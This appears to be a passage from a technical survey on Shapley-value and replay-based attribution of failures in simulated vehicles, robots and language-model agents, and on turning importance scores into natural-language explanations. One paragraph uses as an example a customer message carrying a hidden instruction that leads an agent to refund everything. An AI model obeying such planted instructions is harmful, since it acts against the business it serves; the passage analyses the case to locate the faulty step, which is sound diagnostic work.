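The simulation may contain other randomness that the engineer isn't scoring. Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, faced this problem when they attributed changes in an online advertising system to its inputs. Their scores add up to the change that would have occurred with the noise held fixed, which can differ from the change between two real days. They advise comparing with a similar time, such as the same hour or weekday. In a simulator, the engineer can hold the noise fixed by reusing the same random numbers in every replay.

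Reusing a recorded disturbance in a replay makes sense for a sensor error that would have occurred wherever the cart was. It makes less sense for another driver's braking at step 30, which may have happened only because the automated car cut in. If the car doesn't cut in during the replay, the driver has no reason to brake. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) keeps a recorded value wherever the replay is in the same situation as the original run and draws a new one wherever it differs. This rule suits problems with few states, where a replay can return to the recorded path by chance. A simulated car would almost never return to exactly the same position and speed, so the rule would redraw nearly every value after the first change. Reusing and redrawing values are both compatible with the recorded run, but they can produce different scores.

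### Three gusts and a lane boundary

When a run has more than enough disturbances to cause the failure, leave-one-out effects can all be zero, as in the parliament example. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a computer system that crashes when its load reaches 0.9 units. Three inputs arrive, adding 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 units.

The same arithmetic applies when three gusts push a vehicle sideways by 5, 4 and 9 cm, too quickly for the policy to correct. The vehicle leaves its lane at an offset of 9 cm or more, and the total offset is 18 cm. Without the first gust the offset would have been 13 cm, without the second 14 cm and without the third 9 cm, so the vehicle would still have left its lane in each case. Each gust therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although the vehicle would have stayed in its lane without any gusts.

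The Shapley values are calculated by adding the gusts to the calm run one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and crediting the gust that takes the vehicle out of its lane. The 9 cm gust gets the credit in the four orders where it comes first or second. In the other two, the smaller gusts come first and add up to exactly 9 cm, so the second of them gets the credit. The 9 cm gust therefore scores 2/3, and the smaller gusts score 1/6 each.

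| Gust | Leave-one-out effect on leaving the lane | Shapley value, calm reference | Shapley value, resampled reference | Shapley value for the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 5 cm |
| 4 cm | 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 4 cm |
| 9 cm | 0 | 2/3 | 5/24 | 9 cm |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 3/8 | 18 cm |

The fourth column uses a reference that resamples the gusts. In the example by Sharma and colleagues, each input arrives with probability one half. If each gust does too, the vehicle leaves its lane in five eighths of ordinary runs, and the recorded gusts explain only the remaining three eighths. The 9 cm gust still ranks first, but its share of the total falls from 67% to 56%. More importantly, this vehicle would usually fail on this road, which a ranking against a calm day does not show.

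The last column replaces the yes-or-no outcome with the offset, which determines the robustness in this example. Under either formula, each gust's score now equals its own push, because the pushes add up. The 5 cm gust therefore ranks above the 4 cm gust. They ranked equally when the outcome was leaving the lane, because neither could cause that without the other or the 9 cm gust.

A graded score doesn't always remove the problem, because robustness depends only on the worst moment of a run. Suppose two gusts each push the vehicle 12 cm off centre, the policy recentres it in between, and the robustness is −3 cm. If either gust is removed, the other still causes a 12 cm excursion and the robustness stays at −3 cm. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore zero, although each gust has a Shapley value of 6 cm.

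### The cost for forty time steps

A run with 40 disturbances has $2^{40}$ subsets, about 1.1 trillion. A simulator running 1,000 replays a second would need almost 35 years to test them all. The disturbances can be ordered in 40! ways, about $8 \times 10^{47}$. Summify's *Stanford AA228V I Validation of Safety Critical Systems I Explainability*, an automated lecture summary, gives 40! as the amount of computation for a 40-step cart-pole run. That overstates the work, because many orders share the same subsets, but neither calculation is feasible.

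Permutation sampling uses a random selection of orders. For each order, the engineer starts from the reference run, switches the disturbances to their recorded values one by one and replays the run after each switch. A disturbance's estimated score is the average change it makes over the sampled orders. With 1,000 orders, 40 disturbances take about 40,000 replays, or 40 seconds on the same simulator. In a deterministic simulator, the scores always add up to the correct total, because the changes within each order do.

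The individual scores are estimates. For the 5 cm gust, whose true score is 0.17, 100 random orders give a standard error of about 0.04, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. Small samples can also miss disturbances. When the outcome is yes or no and adding a disturbance never prevents a failure, all the credit in each order goes to the one disturbance that tips the run into failure, so 20 orders can credit at most 20 of the 40 steps.

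*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, which scores the actions of simulated agents, compared its sampled scores with exact values for two simulations with 20 actions each. It measured agreement by cosine similarity, which equals one when two lists of scores are proportional. With 10 samples, the average similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the simulation and the language model behind the agents. With 1,000 samples, it was above 0.99 in every case. The main experiments also used 1,000 samples, but on runs with roughly 270 to 410 actions, which had no exact values for comparison. The largest scores dominate cosine similarity, so it can be high even when the smaller scores are in the wrong order.

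Grouping the time steps takes even less computation. If the engineer divides 40 steps into five phases of eight and switches each phase as a whole, computing exact Shapley values for the phases takes only 32 replays. The result no longer shows which step within a phase mattered, and a harmful error and a helpful one in the same phase can cancel, leaving the phase with a score near zero.

The boundaries between phases also affect the scores. If the three gusts arrive in the order 5, 4 and 9 cm and the engineer puts the first two in one phase, each phase is enough to push the vehicle out of its lane, and both score one half. If the engineer instead puts only the 5 cm gust in the first phase, that phase scores zero and the other scores one. Sampling the single steps and then adding up their scores within each phase avoids this, but requires the extra replays.

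Grouping by type of disturbance can fail as well. *CausalLoss-Fin*, the study of a financial agent's losses, first treated delayed, duplicated and reordered messages as separate families of faults. When it simulated each family alone and combined the changes, the result did not match the recorded pattern of deliveries in 199 of 240 episodes, because some messages can swap places only after delays have bunched them together. It then switched to individual messages, which reproduced the recorded pattern in all 240 episodes.

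### From disturbances to decisions

An engineer can also use replay to score the decisions of vehicles or software agents, which requires an alternative to each recorded action. Li and colleagues list three options: a random action, the action of a fixed reference policy, or a new sample from the policy that produced the recorded action. The last option measures whether the recorded action made a difference compared with what the policy usually does.

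Li and colleagues use a simple game to test whether scores can separate good decisions from luck. The first move selects one of two branches. On one branch, the last move determines whether the player wins. On the other, a coin toss decides and the last move is irrelevant. They report that the last move received a Shapley score of zero on the coin-toss branch, and that the first move scored higher when it led to the other branch. None of the established methods they compared got both right. They want to train agents faster, and they estimate the scores with learned predictions of the return instead of enumerating subsets, so the accuracy of those predictions limits the accuracy of the scores.

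When several vehicles share a road, each can be treated as one player. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used CARLA, a driving simulator, to reconstruct three types of crash from the US road safety agency's records. They took the ten seconds before each crash and divided the road into cells one vehicle long and one lane wide. For each moment, they calculated the probability of a crash if a chosen group of vehicles took the safest available action, the others did what they had actually done, and all vehicles then drove as safely as possible. They added these probabilities over time, computed a Shapley value for each vehicle and rescaled the values to sum to one.

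| Crash | Scores | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 | 3.0 s |
| A car making a U-turn hits a motorcycle, with a third vehicle nearby | Turning car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, third vehicle 0 | 88.5 s |
| A car leaving a petrol station merges into a truck | Merging car 1, truck 0 | 1.6 s |

These scores, which Niu and colleagues call degrees of responsibility, measure only who could have prevented the crash. The motorcycle gets half because it could have stopped. Its score doesn't account for right of way, and the paper lists law and driving conventions among the factors it leaves out. The truck gets zero because the model included no safer alternative to staying in its lane. A real truck might have slowed down, and adding that option to the model could have changed its score.

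Computing time grows quickly, from 3 to 88 seconds when a third vehicle is added. To limit it, Niu and colleagues suggest first discarding every vehicle that could not have lowered the crash probability by changing its own action alone. This filter is a leave-one-out test and has the same weakness. If two vehicles each did enough to cause the crash, neither could have prevented it alone, and the filter would discard both.

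*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* applies the idea to groups of agents driven by language models. It simulates an economy with 10 agents, a financial market with 10 and a social network with 20. An extreme event occurs when a measure of risk, such as the variability of inflation or the spread of opinions, passes a threshold set by experts. Each replay repeats some of the recorded actions and substitutes safe ones for the rest. Because the agents don't decide again, the replays need no calls to a language model, so it is feasible to run hundreds of thousands of them. The disadvantage is the same as in the example of the vehicle at the gate. If one agent's sale led another to sell, the second sale stays in the replay when the first is removed, and the first agent gets no credit for prompting it.

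Adding up the scores by time step shows when the risk built up. In the economy with agents running on GPT-4o mini, the accumulated risk reached 90% of the threshold level about 30% of the way through the run, on average over five runs. In the social network, almost all of the risk built up at the end. The timing in the economy varied widely between runs, so the five-run average is only a rough estimate.

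To test the Shapley scores, the researchers replaced the three highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. For GPT-4o mini in the economy simulation, the risk fell by 36%. Replacing the actions picked by AgenTracer, a rival method, lowered it by 5%, and replacing three random actions raised it by 3.5%. Across all simulations, models and numbers of replaced actions, the Shapley scores did best in 24 of 30 comparisons. For one model in the economy simulation, however, replacing the three top-ranked actions raised the risk by 32%, which was still the best result of any method. In the market simulation, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have identical figures for replacing three actions under all five methods, which looks like a copying error.

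### Which step of a language-model agent went wrong

Language-model agents choose their next step with some randomness, which complicates replay. Suppose an agent answers a customer's message, looks up an order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation, all after the message gave it a hidden instruction to refund everything. The step that issued the money only carried out an earlier decision, so an engineer who blamed that step would fix the wrong part. Other language models don't reliably find the decisive step by reading the log. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, the best such method found it about 14% of the time.

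*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) repeats one step many times with the same model and history, lets the agent continue from there, and counts how often the run still fails. A step counts as important if repeating it often prevents the failure. However, the agent also makes every later decision again. If step 3 was the real mistake, repeating the harmless step 1 gives the agent a new chance at step 3, so step 1 appears to matter just as much.

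Shah blames the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. This is the last step at which deciding again could have saved the run, and it may come well after the original mistake. If an agent misread an order at step 2 but could have checked it at step 6, step 6 gets the blame. The result also depends on the number of repetitions. With few repetitions, a real effect at a late step may not stand out from chance, and an earlier step then gets the blame.

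For failures that need two mistakes together, Shah uses sampling to estimate Shapley values for the steps. In an artificial three-step process where the run fails only if the first two steps both go wrong, the estimated scores were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. The total was 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91 for a process in which each of those two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when repeated. Repeating one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to well above that total. Shah argues that a method needs tests like this one, where the answer is known in advance. The other evidence comes from demonstrations with simulated tools. An agent that really issues refunds can't be replayed safely, and models on shared servers may give different outputs for the same input even at settings meant to prevent it.

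Shah's method varies only the agent's steps, and *CausalLoss-Fin* argues that this biases the result. In its example, an agent checks whether a customer's payment has arrived. The payment went through, but the message confirming it was lost, so the agent closes the case and the customer never gets the goods. An analysis that varies only the agent's actions will show that the agent should have shipped the order, but it can't attribute the failure to the lost message.

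*CausalLoss-Fin* therefore lets the engineer repair messages as well as change actions. It compares three losses. $L_1$ is the agent's loss in the episode as it happened, $L_2$ is the same agent's loss with every message repaired, and $L_3$ is the loss, also with every message repaired, of the best policy available without inside information. The agent's loss then splits exactly into three parts:

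$$L_1 = (L_1 - L_2) + (L_2 - L_3) + L_3$$

The first part is due to the infrastructure and the second to the agent's policy, while the third remains even under the best policy. Shapley values then divide the infrastructure part among the messages. In one episode with a loss of $28.00, the whole loss is due to the infrastructure, and two of the seven faults present account for $14.00 each. An analysis limited to the agent's actions attributes the same $28.00 to the agent's failure to ship at the start.

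The study planted known causes in 545 episodes and added harmless faults to each so that the cause would not be obvious. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each method ranked a true cause first.

| Method | One fault (169) | Two faults, both needed (126) | Two faults, either enough (70) | Agent at fault (180) | Replays per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's actions only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70.5 |
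| Repair one message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest joint repair | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Shapley values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 280.1 |

The zeros in the first row follow from the method's definition, as the study acknowledges, and would appear in any data. The zero for repairing one message at a time is another case of the three-gust problem. Among 320 generated episodes with infrastructure losses, no single repair had any effect in 5.6%, and the effects of single repairs did not add up to the whole loss in 27.8%. These rates come from one simulated payment system. The study also tested only fixed, deterministic procedures, none of them a language model. This made every replay exact, but the results have not been tested on agents that act with some randomness.

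The infrastructure part can be negative. For a policy that ships as soon as it sees any sign of payment, faults reduced the average loss because a missing message sometimes stopped the policy from shipping too early.

The study's objection also applies to rankings of gusts and sensor errors. Such a ranking has no entry for the policy, so it divides the whole failure among the disturbances, even when a better controller would have handled them all. An engineer would have to replay the same noise with a different controller to find out how much the policy contributed to a cart-pole failure.

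### Failures with several correct explanations

Who&When and similar benchmarks label one step or agent as the cause of each failure. MP-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that *CausalLoss-Fin* discusses, rejects this practice because a failure involving several agents often has several plausible attributions. On this view, there is a single correct answer only because the benchmark was built that way. In the example of the three gusts, someone could correctly blame either the 9 cm gust, which was enough alone to cause the failure, or the two smaller gusts, which were enough together.

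*CausalLoss-Fin* answers that Shapley values can split the credit when two faults are each sufficient, so nobody has to choose between them. But splitting the credit discards information that an engineer needs for a repair. Two faults get half the credit each whether either one alone would have caused the loss or it took both. The engineer has to fix both faults in the first case, but only one of them in the second.

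*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) separately lists every minimal set of events whose repair would have prevented the failure. In the gust example, there are two such sets, which pair the 9 cm gust with either the 5 cm or the 4 cm gust. Removing the 9 cm gust is therefore necessary but not sufficient, which cannot be read from its score of 2/3. Finding these sets requires a search over combinations of events. The exhaustive search that the paper uses for comparison stops at pairs, so it would miss a failure that only three repairs together could prevent.

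*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses without a labelled cause. It asks a diagnostic program to choose a step and a replacement action, replays the run with that change, and gives credit if the change works. Several answers can therefore be correct for the same failure. The paper cautions that a successful intervention may not address the earliest cause. A late correction can rescue a run without fixing its first mistake, and that mistake may lead to failure in a later run without the correction.

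## From a ranking to a sentence

Turning a table of scores into a sentence or two means leaving out most of the table and replacing numbers with words. The choice of which scores to keep and how to describe them can change the apparent reason for an action, even when every score is correct.

### Three sentences about one decision

In the braking example, with a gap of 20 m and a demand of 3.75 m/s², speed ranked first against the town scene and the gap ranked first against the motorway scene. The table adds a third comparison, a slow queue with a 10 m gap, a closing speed of 5 m/s and a dry road, where the controller would demand 1.25 m/s².

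| Comparison | Speed | Gap | Wet road | Total | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.59 | 3.50 | The car braked harder than it would in slow town traffic, mainly because it was closing faster. |
| Motorway | 0.71 | 2.08 | 0.65 | 3.43 | The car braked harder than it would in ordinary motorway driving, mainly because the gap was shorter. |
| Queue | 3.44 | −2.03 | 1.09 | 2.50 | The car braked harder than it would in a slow queue because it was closing faster, although the gap was longer. |

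The town and motorway sentences name different reasons for the same braking, and each is accurate only with its comparison attached.

The right adjective also depends on the reference. The same 20 m gap is short compared with the motorway scene and long compared with the queue. A program that prints "because the gap was short" whenever the gap has a large score would be wrong in the queue comparison. There the score is negative, because the extra distance reduced the braking. Before choosing a phrase, the program has to check whether the feature is above or below its reference value and whether the score is positive or negative.

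"Mainly" also needs a definition, because it can mean "more than any other factor" or "more than half". Speed is the largest factor in the difference from the town scene but accounts for only 48% of it, so "mainly" is correct only in the first sense. The gap accounts for 61% of the difference from the motorway scene, so the word is correct in both senses. Percentages become confusing when factors have opposing effects. Speed accounts for 138% of the difference from the queue because the longer gap offset part of its effect. In such cases, it is clearer to name both factors and the direction of each effect.

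### A different scene or a different action

A reference value describes a different scene, but people who ask "why" often have a different action in mind. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a study of self-steering ships under human supervision, cites social science research finding that people typically ask contrastive questions about complex events. For example, a passenger may want to know why the car braked instead of changing lanes. The scores in the table can't explain that, because the braking controller has one output and doesn't evaluate lane changes.

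Some policies give each possible action a numerical preference and take the action with the highest one. An engineer can then score each feature's contribution to the difference between two preferences. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's score for "brake instead of changing lanes" is its score for braking minus its score for changing lanes. If a short gap raises both preferences equally, it scores zero for the contrast, even if it scored highly for braking alone, and the deciding feature might be a van in the next lane.

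Route planners suit this kind of question because they already compare alternatives. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* explains a ship's choice through the planner's cost function, the formula that scores each route, and lets the supervisor compare the chosen route with others. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* does something similar for off-road vehicles whose users expected a different path. It uses inverse optimisation, which finds the costs that would have made a given path the best one.

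### How much to leave out

The simplest selection rule keeps a fixed number of reasons, but the share of the outcome they cover varies. The two largest scores measured against the town scene cover 83% of the difference in braking. If 40 sensor errors contributed equally to a fall, the top two would cover only 5%. A rule that adds reasons until they cover 80% would stop after two for the car and after 32 for the sensor errors. A reader would learn more from a sentence saying that no single sensor error stood out than from a list of 32.

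Selection can also happen before anything is computed or written. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an autonomous taxi that uses a short text summary of its surroundings to decide whether to explain its behaviour. The summary leaves out objects more than 50 m away, so if the taxi slows for a queue 60 m ahead, the summary doesn't show why. A language model then calls for an explanation only if, for safety reasons, the manoeuvre clearly conflicts with the passenger's request, so ordinary driving gets no explanation.

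Merging related features also shortens the list. Speed and gap both describe how quickly the car is running out of room, so an engineer could switch them together as a single feature. The pair then scores 2.81 against the town scene and 2.73 against the motorway scene, about 80% of the difference in both cases. The two references now give similar results, and "the car braked hard mainly because it was running out of room" is accurate for either. However, this sentence doesn't show whether a lower speed or a longer gap would have made more difference.

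As with grouping time steps into phases, the scores depend on whether features are merged before or after scoring. Scoring speed and gap separately against the town scene and then adding the scores gives 2.91, with 0.59 for the wet road. Scoring them as one feature gives 2.81, with 0.69 for the wet road. The results differ because the features multiply one another.

Such interactions are hard to put into words from a score. The wet road's 0.59 is an average of increases that range from 0.13 to 1.25, depending on speed and gap. None of those increases is 0.59, so "the wet road added 0.59 m/s²" would describe a change that never happens in the calculation. A better sentence for this controller is "the car braked 50% harder than it would have on a dry road". That is true at any speed and gap, but an engineer has to find it in the formula or the full table of coalitions, because no single importance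 score contains it.

Turning a value into a word like "close" requires a cut-off. If "close" means under 25 m, gaps of 24.9 m and 25.1 m get different descriptions even though the car brakes almost identically. The word also describes only the feature's value. If the vehicle ahead is just as close in the reference scene, the gap scores zero, and "because it was close" would wrongly explain the difference. *X-Blocks* (2026), a linguistic analysis of driving explanations, finds that vocabulary and grammar vary with the driving situation, so one stock sentence is unlikely to suit every situation.

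### Reasons taken from an imitation of the controller

Researchers made these choices differently in four systems published between 2022 and 2024. The systems are now partly outdated, since recent work increasingly uses large pretrained models to turn what a robot perceives into text, as *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) notes. They are still useful to study because each step from input to wording can be inspected.

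Two of them explain the behaviour of marine vehicles, whose operators may be far away and have only a slow connection. In an earlier approach, described in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), an expert watched videos of underwater missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud. The developers used those explanations to build a model that could answer "why" and "why not" questions. This approach works for any controller, but the quality of the answers is limited by how well the expert understands the controller.

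Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, took the reasons from data instead. They recorded the vehicle's state, such as its battery, location and current objective, and its active behaviour, such as surveying an area or surfacing for a GPS fix. They trained a decision tree to predict the behaviour from the state. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions, so the path through it can serve as the reason. If the path passes through "Was an obstacle found?" and ends at obstacle avoidance, the program stores the behaviour, the reason and the time, and a text generator turns these into a sentence. This version uses no importance scores. Gavriilidis and colleagues reported that the trees captured the main changes of behaviour in early simulations, but they gave no accuracy figures and did not test the sentences on users.

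A year later, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) added importance scores in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*. Their surrogate model approximates the vehicle's entire rule for choosing behaviours, whereas LIME's linear formula approximates a model only near one input. A program reads the vehicle's internal messages and extracts five features: whether a plan is ready, the current objective, its progress, whether the objective has changed and whether there is an obstacle. The surrogate predicts which of six behaviours the vehicle is carrying out, and Shapley values divide that prediction among the five features. The program then records the behaviour and its trigger, and SimpleNLG, a rule-based text generator, produces a grammatical sentence.

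The team collected 5,056 examples from ten simulated missions and compared five kinds of surrogate. They chose a decision tree because people can read it and it predicted the behaviour correctly 89.8% of the time, almost as often as a neural network (89.9%). In a later trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, the tree was right in 99% of 1,331 examples. The trial left out the hold-position behaviour, one of those the tree had confused in simulation, so the higher figure may partly reflect an easier test. The team evaluated the sentences only informally and left a formal user study for later.

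One of their published examples contains a false sentence. The vehicle had started its survey, but the progress feature still had a value that led the tree to predict travel. The operator would have read: "USV Philos is moving towards the objective area to perform a survey." The sentence is grammatical and plausible. The operator couldn't detect the error from the Shapley values either, because they match, to every printed digit, those for a correct sentence about an earlier leg of the same mission, when the vehicle was travelling.

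The scores explain the surrogate's prediction, and they can be computed just as exactly for a wrong prediction as for a right one. The text generator receives only the prediction and its trigger and cannot check either, so an error in the surrogate reaches the text unnoticed. An engineer could catch errors like this one by comparing the predicted behaviour with the behaviour the vehicle reports, and withholding the sentence when they differ. That check would miss a surrogate that predicts the right behaviour from the wrong features. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that an internal state missing from the five features caused many of the tree's mistakes, and the generated sentences cannot include a reason that is not among the features.

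In another example from the same mission, the vehicle changed course around an obstacle and the sentence gave the obstacle as the reason, although the current objective had a Shapley value larger in magnitude (−0.28, compared with −0.06 for the obstacle). The obstacle is probably the more useful answer for an operator, because it was what had changed, but anyone who read the sentence as a report of the scores would get the ranking wrong. The signs can also mislead. The paper describes the scores as dividing up the expected output minus the actual one, the reverse of the usual subtraction. Under that definition, a negative score supports the prediction, but a reader who assumed the usual convention would conclude that the obstacle had counted against avoiding it.

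Some later work keeps the surrogate, while other work removes it. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) builds a surrogate graph of states and actions from recorded drives and uses it to answer questions about what a vehicle intends and why. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) deals with robots whose controller is already a readable tree of behaviours. It builds a causal model directly from that tree and from knowledge about its parts, so no imitation step can introduce errors. The paper reports correct explanations in real time for a wide range of trees, but the method doesn't apply to a neural network.

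### Obstacles that push a robot off its path

Amar Halilovic and colleagues applied LIME to a robot's path planner and presented the result as a picture. *Explainable Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, 2025) dates the method to a 2022 paper with Lindner, and *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN* (Halilović and Krivić, 2024) describes a later version. The robot has a planned route to its goal, and a second planner repeatedly works out the next stretch using a small map of nearby obstacles. The method is meant to explain why that stretch departs from the planned route.

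The program divides the map into obstacles, then replaces some of them with free space and reruns the planner. For each altered map, it measures how far the new path strays from the planned route. LIME fits a linear formula to the results, and each obstacle's coefficient determines its colour. Green means the obstacle increased the deviation, red means it reduced it, and a stronger colour means a larger coefficient. Free space is an easy reference value to picture, but the robot would never encounter the building with a wall removed.

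Halilović and Krivić then put three of these pictures into words. In one, a robot is about to pass through a doorway with a wall on either side, the right one coloured green and the left one red. They write that one wall increases the deviation and the other decreases it, squeezing the robot into the doorway. Their sentence includes both opposing factors, whereas a list of "main reasons" might have dropped one.

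A second picture is harder to put into words. It shows a green chair blocking the doorway and a red wall. By the colour rule, the robot would have deviated more without the wall. This is because the wall prevented the planner from connecting a path around the chair, so the robot had stopped and was turning on the spot. From the colours alone, someone might wrongly write that the wall kept the robot on course. The paper's sentence is correct, but writing it required knowing what the robot was doing.

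The standard wording for green, "without that segment, the local plan would deviate less", is also stronger than the scores justify. It describes a leave-one-out effect, whereas a LIME coefficient comes from a fit over many combinations of obstacles. If two chairs stand in a doorway and either alone would block it, removing just one leaves the path unchanged, so the sentence is false for both. But if the fit halves a combination's weight for each chair removed, as in the braking example, each chair gets a coefficient equal to a third of the full deviation, and both turn green. Running the planner once with only one chair removed would test the sentence directly for that chair.

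Speed was the main practical problem. The planner produces a new path every 200 milliseconds, and LIME was too slow to match that even with few altered maps. Halilović and Krivić therefore trained a neural network on 240 LIME pictures to draw similar ones without running the planner. It takes about 0.25 seconds per picture. They judged its output by eye and found some blurring and changed colours, but no loss of the main message. The network imitates LIME, which already imitates the planner, and they did not test it systematically in very complex surroundings.

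According to Halilovic's 2025 account, a 2023 paper then added sentences to the pictures, a 2024 user study found that people usually preferred pictures and sentences together, and more recent work has the robot plan its explanations along with its other actions. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* instead uses a language model to generate explanations from camera images and a predicted path.

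### Simulated futures for a lane change

The fourth system explains a simulated self-driving car that shares the road with other vehicles. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, call it CEMA. In their main example, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car moves to the left lane. A passenger asks why. CEMA answers in five steps:

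1. It rewinds the simulation to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 possible futures from there. The other vehicle's goal and route vary from one to the next, and the car changes lanes in some futures and not in others.
3. It compares the average outcome with and without the lane change, such as the time to reach the goal, the sideways acceleration and whether a collision occurred. The outcome with the largest difference supplies a reason in terms of the car's aims.
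4. It describes each vehicle by yes-or-no features, such as "decelerates" or "is slower than us", and fits a logistic regression (a formula that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event) to predict the lane change from them. The features with the largest weights supply reasons in terms of other vehicles.
5. SimpleNLG turns the top-ranked reason into a sentence.

In the example, the passenger learns that changing lanes will shorten the journey, then asks a follow-up question and learns that the vehicle ahead will be slower than the car. Each reply gives one reason, and the passenger chooses whether to ask for more. This is a better way to select reasons than giving a fixed list. CEMA also answers contrastive questions, such as why the car isn't going straight, by comparing futures in which the car goes straight with those in which it doesn't.

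CEMA's explanations also depend on a reference, although they don't state it. "Because vehicle 1 is slowing down" means "compared with the futures in which vehicle 1 does something else", and those futures come from the planner's predictions of what other drivers might do. Unlike replay, CEMA lets everything vary and identifies features that tend to accompany the lane change. If the other vehicle decelerates in exactly the futures where it turns right, the data give no basis for dividing the weight between the two.

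CEMA uses cut-offs to turn numbers into words. It averages a vehicle's acceleration over a stretch of the simulation and prints "accelerate" if the average is above a small threshold, "decelerate" if it is below the negative of that threshold, and "maintain velocity" if it is in between. It scores the time before the car's action separately from the time during and after it, so that early and late events don't cancel each other out.

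Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four traffic scenarios, and the causes it found agreed with expert explanations in all four. Those explanations came from the paper that introduced the car's planner, and two of its authors also worked on CEMA, so the experts were not independent. The main causes still ranked highest when the researchers added vehicles to the lane-change scenario, for a total of 20 vehicles and 180 features, and when they simulated fewer futures.

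For the user ratings, 54 people watched videos of the scenarios and wrote their own explanations. The researchers picked the 25 best for each scenario and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people rated samples of these on a five-point scale. About half of these raters saw the explanations that came from the car marked in bold.

| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
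| CEMA's marked in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No marking | 3.09 | 3.10 |

These averages are for people with no experience of automated driving and are calculated from the coefficients of the published statistical model. They support the claim that people rated CEMA about as highly as good explanations by other lay people. They fit less well with the paper's statement that CEMA scored significantly higher when its explanations were unmarked, since the two kinds are level in that row and CEMA has a small lead where people knew which explanations came from the car. The raters saw only a video, not the planner's calculations, so they could judge whether an explanation sounded right but not whether it gave the planner's actual reason.

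People who read the explanations before answering the trust questions reported about 0.11 points more trust in self-driving cars than people who answered the questions first. All participants rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and others, so we can't attribute the difference to CEMA's alone.

### What a template guarantees

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills from the table, such as "Compared with [scene], the car braked harder mainly because [reason]." SimpleNLG similarly builds a grammatical sentence from a given subject, verb and object. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can test every phrase before anyone relies on it. If the program handles ranks, signs and units correctly, any scores in the sentence will match the table.

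The guarantee covers only the copying step. It doesn't ensure that the program selected the highest score, as the example of the marine vehicle's obstacle showed, or that the scores describe the real controller.

A template also can't express anything its designers did not foresee. CEMA's features cover acceleration, relative speed, stopping and manoeuvres, but not distance. If a short gap were the reason for a lane change, the explanation would have to cite something else, probably the other vehicle's speed, and the passenger couldn't tell that distance was never an option. Templates written for single reasons can't express interactions either, unless someone has written a phrase like "half as hard again as on a dry road" in advance, along with a rule for when it applies.

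Fixed phrases also tend to overstate certainty. When asked whether entering a roundabout without stopping could lead to a collision, CEMA answers, without qualification, that it does not cause one. Even if none of the 100 simulated futures contained a collision, the risk could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound holds only if the simulator predicts other drivers well. CEMA's template doesn't include the number of simulations, though it could.

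A template filled from one decision's scores also leaves out how that decision connects to the ones around it. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) points out that a robot makes hundreds of interdependent decisions a second.

Gyevnar and colleagues accepted these restrictions because they considered the alternative worse. When they described the four scenarios to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, it identified the right causes in only two, and its answers changed from one attempt to the next. By 2025, members of the group were using language models to write explanations. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) let a language model query the simulator, for instance by removing a vehicle or making it turn, and then write the explanation from the results. In ten driving scenarios, access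 to the simulator raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7% for each of five language models, although another language model judged the correctness.

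## Explanations written by language models

Unlike a template, a language model can describe almost anything, including how two features interacted, and can answer follow-up questions. But it can also misstate the feature importance scores.

Engineers usually select the three or four features with the largest importance scores and put them in a prompt. For each feature, they include its name, value, score and sign, a short description of what it measures, and often its average in the data. They also include a description of the system's task, instructions for reading the scores, and rules for length and content. The language model then writes a narrative of at most a few paragraphs.

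An earlier version of the procedure hid the features' names. Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei (2023), in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, trained two small language models on charts of importance scores paired with descriptions by computer science experts. The experts wrote 700 descriptions, but only 469 passed a manual check for accuracy, so people also make mistakes at this task. Before training, the researchers replaced each feature's name with a placeholder such as F4, and a program restored the names afterwards. This was meant to help the models apply what they learned from one dataset to another, but it also removed any information about whether a feature ought to raise or lower the outcome. Later systems supply the real names and values, because a model can't write a sensible story about a loan or a road without them. Many of the errors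 in later studies come from the model's existing associations with those names.

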